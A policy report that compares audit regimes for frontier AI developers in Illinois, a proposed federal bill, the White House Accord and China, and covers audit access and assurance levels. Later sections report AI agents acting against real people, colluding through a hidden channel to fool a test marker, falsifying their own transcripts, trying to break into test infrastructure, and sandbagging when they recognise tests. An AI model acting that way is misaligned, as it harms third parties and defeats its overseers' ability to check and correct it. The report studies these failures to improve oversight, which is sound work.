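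The bill's standard for adequate safeguards is hard to apply. The safeguards must make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose Larkmoor's model would save companies $20 billion a year, and the verifier thinks it adds a one in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, so the model passes. If the chance were one in 400, the expected damage would be $25 billion and the model would fail. No existing test can distinguish those two probabilities, so the verifier's conclusion would depend on judgment.

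The reporting rules are better designed. The verifier must report at least every six months and send each report to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has seven more to state whether the plan is adequate. Officials can read the unredacted report and the material behind it. The verifier must also report within seven days if it learns that its earlier approval no longer holds, for example because the model has gained a new ability.

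The bill would also let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a finding, check that a developer had fixed a problem, or follow up a safety incident or a major change to a model. The schedule would stop officials from neglecting a company that looked safe, and the discretionary power would let them act on a tip. American inspections of accounting firms already combine scheduled and discretionary checks in a similar way.

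A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The bill's ordinary fine is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that skipped an audit for a year could therefore face $365 million in fines, compared with $1 million for a first offence in Illinois.

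The federal bill is more lenient than Illinois about false statements in the report a developer publishes with each new model. A developer would break the federal rule only if it knew that a statement was inaccurate or misleading. Larkmoor sincerely believed its score of 31, so it would not break this rule, but in Illinois it would have to show that its testing was reasonable. The bill is stricter about the report that a very large developer must send the Under Secretary after each assessment. The developer would be fined for any material misrepresentation or omission in that report, whether or not it knew of it. False information in a developer's registration statement would carry a fine of $10,000 a day, also regardless of what the developer knew.

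### The bill's prospects

No part of the FRONTIER Act was law in December 2026. Trahan, one of its sponsors, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without fellow sponsor Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau, Frame and colleagues summarise in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

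Trahan's rewrite would also let stronger state laws survive, according to an outline she released on 19 November. She had not published the full text, Broadband Breakfast reports in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July version of the bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as third-party audits, and Trahan's office named the Illinois law as one of that version's targets.

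If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Even so, when a state legislator, an industry representative and a privacy advocate spoke on a panel in Washington on 1 December, none predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

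The Illinois Act lets a developer comply with a federal scheme instead, but only if that scheme requires independent audits at least as demanding as its own. Congress could still override this provision.

### Outside checks that companies have promised

Six technology chiefs signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Baker Botts's *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the companies agreed to four layers of control. They would monitor models during training and use, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check it independently, and have an independent board committee review the audit reports and enforce any repairs. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) calls this a light regulatory approach and notes that the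 president described it as corporate "self-policing".

Administration officials and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its controls, and its board committee is to aim to hold its first review. If the companies keep to these dates, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them.

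The Accord has no formal means of enforcement, and its audit reports go to the company's board. It may still have some indirect legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public and has already opened an investigation of several AI companies. If a signatory falsely claimed to have an auditor, the commission could easily prove deception, but it would be harder to prove if the signatory had hired a weak one.

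Anthropic and OpenAI have made a more demanding promise, to host embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies do this. Anthropic committed itself without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

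An embedded evaluator could notice things an annual auditor would miss, such as engineers quietly using an untested model. OpenAI's outside investigators had six days at its offices after the Hugging Face break-in, whereas someone already working there would know whom to ask. But these arrangements are private, so companies can decide who comes in, what the evaluators may publish and when they must leave, unless they give up that right by contract.

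Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for a long time may start to see things as the staff do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, but it employs them itself and limits how long each one stays at a site. AI developers could adopt a similar limit now, but only a legislature can make the evaluators government employees.

### China's check before release

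China requires a check before a chatbot reaches the public, and the state takes part directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* in 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers chatbots open to the general public, and companies complete the process before launch. The Measures don't apply to systems that a company or research institute uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

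The company does the first part itself or hires someone to do it. TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, describes how to do it. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list it should refuse and no more than 5% of those on a list it should answer. The second limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

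A company that assesses itself can repeat the test until its model passes. A model that answers acceptably 88% of the time has about a 3% chance of reaching 90% on a sample of 1,000 questions, but the chance of passing at least once rises with every attempt. Officials therefore run their own checks. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that staff from the Cyberspace Administration's local offices were putting batches of questions to companies' models and reviewing their training data. An employee of one company said it failed the first time without a clear reason and passed months later, after some guesswork.

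By the end of 2024 the administration had accepted filings for 302 services, so the state can evidently run such checks in large numbers. The checks mainly test whether a model's answers respect China's political rules, avoid discrimination and don't infringe other people's rights. Illinois's concerns are mostly different. A model could pass and still be able to help someone make a weapon in ways the questions didn't cover, and a company could use a far more dangerous model in-house without filing anything.

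The Chinese scheme avoids the commercial conflict of interest because companies neither choose nor pay the officials who test their models. But the officials have a political interest instead, and no independent body publicly reviews their decisions. Other governments could use the same structure to check different things. Companies would assess their own models, models could not pass by refusing every question, and officials would retest them before release.

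### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor

The five arrangements differ mostly in how much control the developer has over the person checking it.

| Scheme | Who chooses the checker | What officials receive | Who oversees the checker | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Redacted report | No body named | Signed, audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The developer | Redacted report, and apparently an unredacted copy | No body named | Bill under revision |
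| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The developer, from a licensed list | Full report at least every six months | Commerce Department | Bill under revision |
| White House Accord | The developer | No report promised | The developer's board committee reviews the results | Voluntary, auditors due by 31 December |
| China's filing | The state | Company's assessment and the state's own results | The state itself | In force since 2023 |

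In all the American schemes, the developer pays the auditor. Illinois forbids the developer to make payment depend on the result, and bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The second rule clearly rules out an auditor that owns shares in Larkmoor. It is less certain that it rules out one that also sells Larkmoor $10 million a year of consulting, which is the sort of bribe economists have warned about. The FRONTIER Act would leave the details to regulations, which must require verifiers to disclose where their money comes from.

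Neither the Illinois Act nor the federal bill prevents a developer from changing auditors. Larkmoor can't refuse to pay for a harsh report, but it can hire another auditor next year, and auditors know this. The threat of losing a client is unusually strong in AI because there are so few customers. If an audit firm earns $5 million from each of its two clients, losing one would halve its income, whereas a big accounting firm can lose a client with little effect on its income.

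An AI law could copy the reform that made Gujarat's auditors more honest. The state would assign auditors from a licensed list and collect their fees along with the registration charge that Illinois already levies. A milder remedy would be to appoint auditors for a fixed term of about three years. American listed companies that dismiss their auditor must announce it, and the auditor can state publicly whether it agrees with their account. Illinois does not require this of AI developers.

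The auditors also need checking. Illinois requires only that they be competent and follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and it assigns no official to inspect their work. Under the federal bill, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had pointed out the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This would push verifiers to list every weakness they can think of, which might offset their wish to please the client but could also make the serious findings harder to spot.

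The bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few small organisations would take the job, since one claim could bankrupt them. But a careless verifier would face no damages, so deterring carelessness would depend on the Commerce Department's willingness to withdraw licences. Capping damages instead would give verifiers a financial reason to be careful.

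Overseeing auditors also costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the responsible state agency's estimate that registering auditors and receiving complaints about them would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The estimate covers AI auditors of all kinds, not just the few that could examine a frontier developer.

### Officials or private firms

Stein and colleagues compared nine regimes and found no single best way to divide work between public and private auditors. They argue that the right division depends on how dangerous the industry is, how sensitive the information is and how expensive it is to verify a company's claims. They therefore want officials involved in the most dangerous tests of frontier models, but would leave governance and security audits to private firms.

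By that standard, Illinois has chosen the right kind of auditor for the job it set, because reading records and testing whether a company followed its own procedures is ordinary audit work. But Stein and colleagues' recommendation depends on supervision by a public body, which Illinois does not provide. Illinois also leaves the dangerous tests to the developers and whomever they invite. The federal bill would add much of the missing supervision but would still have private verifiers judge the most dangerous models.

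Public auditing also depends on political support. A legislature can cut an agency's staff, as California's utility commission shows on a smaller scale, and an industry-friendly administration might test very little. A private auditor with a legal duty keeps working whoever is in power, which is an advantage of the Illinois design and may explain part of its appeal to states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the December panel that his colleagues are looking for a way to require audits without expanding government. He also raised the obvious problem that companies would select and pay their own auditors.

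Officials and private firms can also share the work. The state could appoint a private auditor, read the full report and repeat a few of the tests each year with its own small team. If the team received ten reports a year, each containing 20 tests, and chose ten of the 200 tests at random to repeat, each test would have a 5% chance of being chosen. An auditor that falsified four of its tests would have about a 19% chance of being exposed that year. That risk would matter very little if the penalty were a warning, but it would matter if the auditor could lose its licence.

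### Checklists, shortages and cost

Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association for technology companies, objects that lawmakers have not yet defined what an AI audit would measure or against which standards. He suggests drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. His objection is fair, because the Illinois Act refers to generally accepted auditing standards, which don't yet exist for AI. But auditors learn what to standardise by doing audits, so waiting for complete standards would slow their development. The United States began requiring audits of listed companies' accounts in the 1930s, before auditors had settled their general standards.

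A more worrying objection is that auditing companies against their own promises rewards those that promise little. Suppose a rival of Larkmoor promises only "appropriate" testing. Its auditor can hardly find a breach, while Larkmoor gets a bad report for missing its two-week target. The next year, Larkmoor's lawyers will recommend the same vague wording. By Zhu's count, developers were weakening their commitments more often than strengthening them even before audits began.

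Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year, and the licensed verifier would judge whether the framework was adequate. Illinois has weaker safeguards against vague frameworks. Its Act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including internal use of models, and requires the developer to publish a justification for any material change. An auditor could note that a change made the framework vaguer, but the Act doesn't require auditors to do so.

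There is a serious shortage of qualified auditors. An Illinois auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety, and most such people work for developers or a handful of small research organisations. The federal bill would let verifiers subcontract some of their work, and would require Congress's audit office to report every year on the supply of verifiers. Developers' duty to be verified would not take effect until the Under Secretary had licensed a verifier with room to take on a client. This avoids imposing a duty that nobody can meet, but if the department never licensed anyone, the duty would never begin. Illinois chose a fixed date, which puts pressure on the market to produce auditors but may produce some bad ones.

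For the biggest companies, cost is the weakest objection to a required audit. A $5 million audit is about 0.01% of Larkmoor's turnover. For a company just over the Illinois threshold of $500 million, it is about 1% of turnover, which is noticeable but bearable. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. High thresholds reduce this risk because the rules fall on the incumbents. But they also let a well-funded newcomer build a dangerous model before it has earned enough to need an audit.

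Cooley warns developers that audit reports may also become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. For the public, guiding regulators is much of the purpose of an audit. But staff may write less down once they know that an auditor, and perhaps a court, will read it. A law can partly prevent this by specifying which records a developer must keep, such as every test run and the number of attempts allowed. The Illinois Act requires developers to keep the auditor's report, but not the test records the auditor would need.

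Timing remains a problem even with good auditors and records. If Larkmoor released its model in February and the auditor arrived in November, the report would describe a product that had been on sale for nine months and might already have a successor. The federal bill would shorten this gap by requiring reports every six months, and China's filing requirement closes the gap for the services it covers. Neither Illinois nor the federal bill would make a developer wait for an auditor before releasing a model.

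## What an examination of a developer involves

An examiner checking Larkmoor's claims first has to decide what access to ask for. A customer's account is enough to check some claims, but others require access to staff and internal records. Deeper access costs more and puts more of the company's secrets at risk, so examiners shouldn't ask for full access every time.

### What each kind of access can settle

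The simplest kind of access is query access, which lets examiners send questions to the finished product and read the answers, as any customer can. With this access, examiners can refute a claim that a safeguard works by finding one successful attack, but confirming the claim is harder. Suppose they attack Larkmoor's filter 300 times and fail every time. A filter that lets through 1% of such attacks would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all 300.

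Reporting how long testers took to get past a safeguard is therefore more useful. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got past the safeguards of every system they tested, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time they needed to find a general method of doing so rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

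Examiners need a version of the model without its safeguards, because the safeguards can hide capabilities from anyone who tests only the finished product. If Larkmoor's model scores 58 without its filter and 2 with it, only the filter keeps the public from getting the knowledge, and the examiners should focus on the filter.

A low score without safeguards is still ambiguous, since the model may not have tried. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and examiners who can read it have a better chance of telling whether the model tried. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI system reviewed the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. The review helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it caught many cases of cheating. Test logs are just as useful for checking claims about procedure. They would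 show that Larkmoor's staff worked on the biology test for two days, and that one run scored 58.

Examiners who have the weights can study the model's internal activity and train it further. If Larkmoor's model still couldn't answer the questions after extra training in virology, the claim that it lacks the capability would be much stronger. Testing the model after further training also matters if someone might steal the weights, because a thief could train it too.

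None of this shows whether a contractor could copy the weights, or which models the engineers use in-house. To find out, examiners have to ask people and read records. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts such information into four kinds: structural (policies and organisation charts), procedural (internal reports and designs of controls), operational (interviews and incident records) and technical (logs, code and monitoring systems). The paper is about a company's own auditors, but outside examiners need the same information.

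| Access | Capability claims | Safeguard claims | Security claims | Procedure claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Can refute a claim of absence | Can refute | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Version without safeguards | Can refute, and gives some support for absence | Shows how much depends on the safeguards | Almost nothing | Can cast doubt on a reported score |
| Reasoning and logs | Helps show whether the model tried | Shows whether monitoring caught real misuse | May reveal a past breach | Can confirm or refute, if the logs are genuine |
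| Weights | Strongest support for absence | Shows whether safeguards survive further training | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Staff and records | Reveals models nobody mentioned | Shows who can switch safeguards off | Main evidence | Main evidence |

No single row of the table is enough to verify all four kinds of claim. For example, an examiner with only the weights would learn a lot about Larkmoor's model but hardly anything about how Larkmoor operates as a developer.

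### Four levels of assurance

An audit report is easier to use if readers know how hard the auditor looked, so Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates.

| Level | Time | Access | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with its reasoning visible and safety filters on or off; written statements from the company | Abilities that take great skill to draw out; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
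| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Removal of all safeguards; samples of logs; internal safety documents; interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their weights; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
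| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspection of hardware; unannounced visits by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that every frontier developer start with audits at AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), and that the few companies with the most advanced models move up to AAL-2 soon. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

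Larkmoor's omitted test run shows how the levels differ. An AAL-1 auditor would largely accept the company's account of its tests and could discover the problem only by testing the model again and getting a higher score. An AAL-2 auditor would ask for samples of the logs. If Larkmoor had run the biology test 12 times and the auditor picked three runs at random, the auditor would have a 25% chance of picking the one that scored 58. An AAL-3 auditor would see all 12 runs. Only an AAL-4 auditor would be well placed to notice forged records.

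The levels describe an auditor's time and access better than its skill, and a weak team could spend months at a company and still miss obvious problems. AAL-3 also requires someone other than the developer to pay the auditor, so none of the American audit schemes, in which developers pay, could reach that level as they stand.

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect secrets. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, though only with large investments. The examinations that outsiders published in 2026 were narrower than AAL-2, though some examiners had part of the access that AAL-2 involves.

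### Britain's cyber tests

AISI has tested more frontier models than most public bodies have. It has no legal right to access them and relies on voluntary agreements with the developers, as Country News reports. In its hacking tests, AISI places a model in a simulated computer network and measures how far the model gets without human help.

One of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model became the first to finish all 32 steps, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. The model was still improving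 at that limit, so AISI expected it to do better with a bigger budget.

The model failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned that this didn't show the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office computers. The caution was justified, because in results published in May the same model solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Ten attempts are too few to show that the model had improved at The Last Ones, but a claim in April that it couldn't complete Cooling Tower would have been out of date within weeks.

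Small samples also make thresholds unreliable. Mythos Preview scored 73% on AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles in April. A later AISI comparison put it at 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 71.4%, a gap that The Decoder notes is within the margin of error. A rule that took effect at 70% would have covered Mythos Preview based on the first score but not the second.

Both networks lacked defenders, so AISI could not be sure whether the model could attack a well-protected organisation. It then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy has strict access controls and automated protection on its computers, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published on 1 December. GPT-6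 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
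| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

The December result is strong evidence of a capability but has important limits. Nobody was watching the network, and a human security team might have noticed the intruder. AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than intended. But AISI also noted that a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the results should not be read as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened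 organisation.

The tests also do not show whether OpenAI's safeguards work, because AISI ran the models without them. AISI could not learn from the tests how OpenAI protects the weights or what its staff do with the models.

### When test agents reach real people

AISI's tests have also gone wrong. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had been comparing seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

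In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem and has found no evidence of real harm, but it admits that the runs sometimes came close to causing it.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough. It detected the traffic only afterwards. AISI is now restricting internet access, watching tests as they run, and checking that each task has a legitimate solution.

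That last measure may be the most important. Some of the 122 runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond its task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in a separate set of tests, an agent given a puzzle made unsolvable by mistake tried to get into AISI's testing infrastructure from an outside service. Some agents in the July incident misbehaved even with correct instructions, but examiners could remove faulty tasks as a cause with little effort by solving every task themselves first.

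### METR's investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a similar hacking test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of what an outside examination of such an incident involves. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August.

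They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to communicate through a shared software store. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automated marker worked, so that they could fool it. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be attacked in the required way, and the agents that began looking for a way to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

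OpenAI had restricted access to the model that made up about 95% of the agents after the incident, so METR could not question it and based these findings mainly on records. It read the messages themselves and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The original plan was a two-day visit. At that stage METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. A set chosen that way can't show how many agents saw the messages but didn't join the attack. METR pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well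 over 95% of the activity on the board. Any examiner could use a check like this to test whether a developer's records are complete without relying on the developer's assurance.

Complete logs can still be inaccurate, even when the company is honest. Some agents had experimented with falsifying their own transcripts, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. It saw no sign of large-scale falsification but could not rule it out.

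The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. METR gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages, made mistakes that the team was slow to notice, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR had no specific evidence that they lied but could not rule it out. It also says nobody could have done the investigation in the time available without them.

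The agreed questions left out much that a regulator would want to know, including whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. Agents had been using similar message boards since May, but those events fell outside METR's remit. METR acknowledges that its wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced its judgment when drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. An examiner with a legal right of entry would feel less of that pressure.

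### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can spoil an examination even when the examiner has excellent access. Tests often look artificial, with neat instructions, invented companies and a clear goal, and a model may have found a description of the test in its training data or online.

Suppose Larkmoor's model could answer 58 questions, but it recognises 40% of them as part of a test of dangerous knowledge and deliberately answers those wrongly. Its score falls to about 35. If the regulator writes 100 new questions and the model recognises them just as often, the regulator also gets about 35. The two results agree, but both are wrong for the same reason. An independent test protects against a developer's carelessness or dishonesty, but not against a model that hides what it knows whoever runs the test. The regulator's test might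 even be easier to recognise if the regulator's staff know less about how customers use the model.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, because if it thinks a scenario is fictional, it may take risks it would avoid in reality. AISI can't yet say when the agents in its July incident understood that their targets were real, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. OpenAI's agents knew they were taking a test, because they had read the paper describing it. They spent days trying to get round a transcript check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never installed.

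Awareness is hard to measure because a model may recognise a test without saying so in writing. Rule-breaking leaves more evidence. In hacking tests, AISI found attempts to break the rules in 7.8% of runs by Claude Mythos Preview, 9.1% by Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% by GPT-5.5, 12.6% by GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% by GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures, since the automated monitor may have missed some cases. They don't measure awareness, because a model can cheat without thinking about who is watching. Examiners also can't rely on a model's own account. When AISI asked about the rule-breaking, the models described their actions as wrong in fewer than half of cases, The Decoder reports.

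One response is to read records of real use, where the model has less reason to think it is being tested. If a model does something dangerous in one session out of 100,000, examiners who review 100,000 sessions have a 63% chance of seeing it, and they need to review about 300,000 for a 95% chance. Software can do the first pass, but if it wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000, people will have to read about 300 false alarms. Records of real use also contain customers' private information, and they can't show what a model would do in a situation that hasn't come up.

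Examiners can also make tests more like ordinary work, read the model's reasoning, and study its internal activity for signs of deliberate underperformance, which Brundage and colleagues include in an AAL-2 audit. For GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about whether the results could be misleading. The answers increased METR's confidence, although they were still OpenAI's own claims. None of these methods is reliable alone, so an examiner should be most confident when test scores, reasoning and records of real use agree.

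### Protecting secrets

Every examiner with deep access is one more person who could leak sensitive material. Leaked model weights are the worst case, because whoever has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Customers' conversations, details of unreleased models and test questions about weapons also need protection.

Gomez and colleagues explain that giving auditors technical information makes an audit more reliable but also increases the security risk. They suggest different levels of access for different auditors, secure rooms for the most sensitive material, and limits on how long access lasts and how much an auditor can retrieve. Brundage and colleagues would let a few members of the team read certain documents at the company's offices, under a strict confidentiality agreement, and use AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. Given METR's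 experience with AI analysts, examiners should check such summaries against a sample of the originals.

Most examinations can be done without removing the weights from the developer's premises. Examiners at Larkmoor could train and test the model on the company's own machines, though Larkmoor might then be able to see their questions. A regulator that wanted its own copy of the weights would need security at least as good as Larkmoor's, and so would any private auditor it hired.

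### Staff, money and computing power

Running a test can be cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Ten runs of the more expensive model would cost about $4,300. But designing the Zero Energy network took outside specialists and a government security agency, and AISI will need to keep building new networks, because by May models had already reached success rates near 100% on the longest tasks in one of its test suites.

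Reading records at scale costs far more. METR used about $400,000 of computing in six days at OpenAI, or roughly $22,000 per day for each of its three investigators. OpenAI covered this with free credits for its models. It also raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, which METR says was very helpful.

A regulator can use these figures to make a rough budget. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, or roughly three a year. For six developers releasing three models a year each, AAL-1 audits of every model would cost $5.4 million to $10.8 million a year. A yearly AAL-2 audit of each company would add at least $6 million. AAL-3 audits of all six, at perhaps $4 million each, would cost $24 million. These sums are modest for a government and much less than developers spend on a single large model.

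Skilled staff are harder to find than funding. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a body covering the EU or the United States would need hundreds of staff, assuming that officials do much of the most sensitive testing themselves. They advise public institutes to build expertise by carrying out audits, and to fund the work through a mix of public money and industry fees.

Staff who rely on the developer's equipment are only partly independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. Evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computing power, funding and model access behind it were never more than partly independent. Most of the African projects were much smaller than an audit of a frontier developer, but METR was in a similar position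 at OpenAI, which could have withdrawn the credits, the data or the invitation. In the joint exercises, by contrast, the EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed. To examine Larkmoor independently, a regulator would need its own tests and its own computing power to analyse the results.

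## Choosing which claims to audit

A regulator that can carry out only a few thorough audits a year has to choose which claims to examine. The Gujarat experiment supports letting officials choose, since their choices reduced pollution far more than random assignment would have. But a developer that knows officials will never pick its claim has little reason to be truthful, which is an argument for selecting some claims at random. A sensible scheme uses both methods, though the right proportions are hard to determine.

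### What can set off an audit

If a regulator picks claims at random, every claim has the same chance of an audit, so a developer can't avoid one by persuading the regulator or attract one by being unpopular. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a paper on how the US tax authority picks returns to audit, explains that deterrence needs some randomness because people who know they will escape an audit may stop complying. It also warns that there is little evidence on whether taxpayers know their chances, and that studies of whether audits deter them have had mixed results. AI developers are few and have good lawyers, so they would probably know the odds better than most taxpayers.

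The drawback of random audits is that most of the claims they check will be true. A regulator can use them to estimate how common false claims are, but a good estimate takes many audits. If it audits four random claims and finds nothing wrong, more than half of all claims could still be false. After 20 clean audits, it could be fairly confident that no more than about 14% were false.

A risk score ranks claims by features that suggest trouble, such as the size of the decision and how hard the claim is to verify, both of which Wirick and colleagues suggested to utility commissions. Larkmoor's letter might get points because the model is going on public sale and the report doesn't state the number of attempts. But a score reflects only the problems its designers thought of, so any sensible one would have ranked Volkswagen's diesel cars low.

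Incidents are the audit trigger that politicians and the press notice. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation of the social network X, under a law other than the AI Act, after sexually explicit fake images appeared on it (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). On 11 September, when a journalist asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman mentioned recalling AI models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). An audit triggered by an incident comes after some harm has happened. It can also discourage honest reporting, because if Larkmoor reports three incidents and a rival hides five, Larkmoor gets the audit. A regulator can reduce this problem by treating late or missing reports as worse signs than prompt ones.

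Tips can reveal things that no document contains. The AI Office has an anonymous channel for people who work with model developers. They can write in any EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel for complaints about that model's developer. Tips depend on an insider who recognises the problem and is willing to risk reporting it. Some tipsters will have a grudge, and a company that builds on Larkmoor's model may also compete with Larkmoor.

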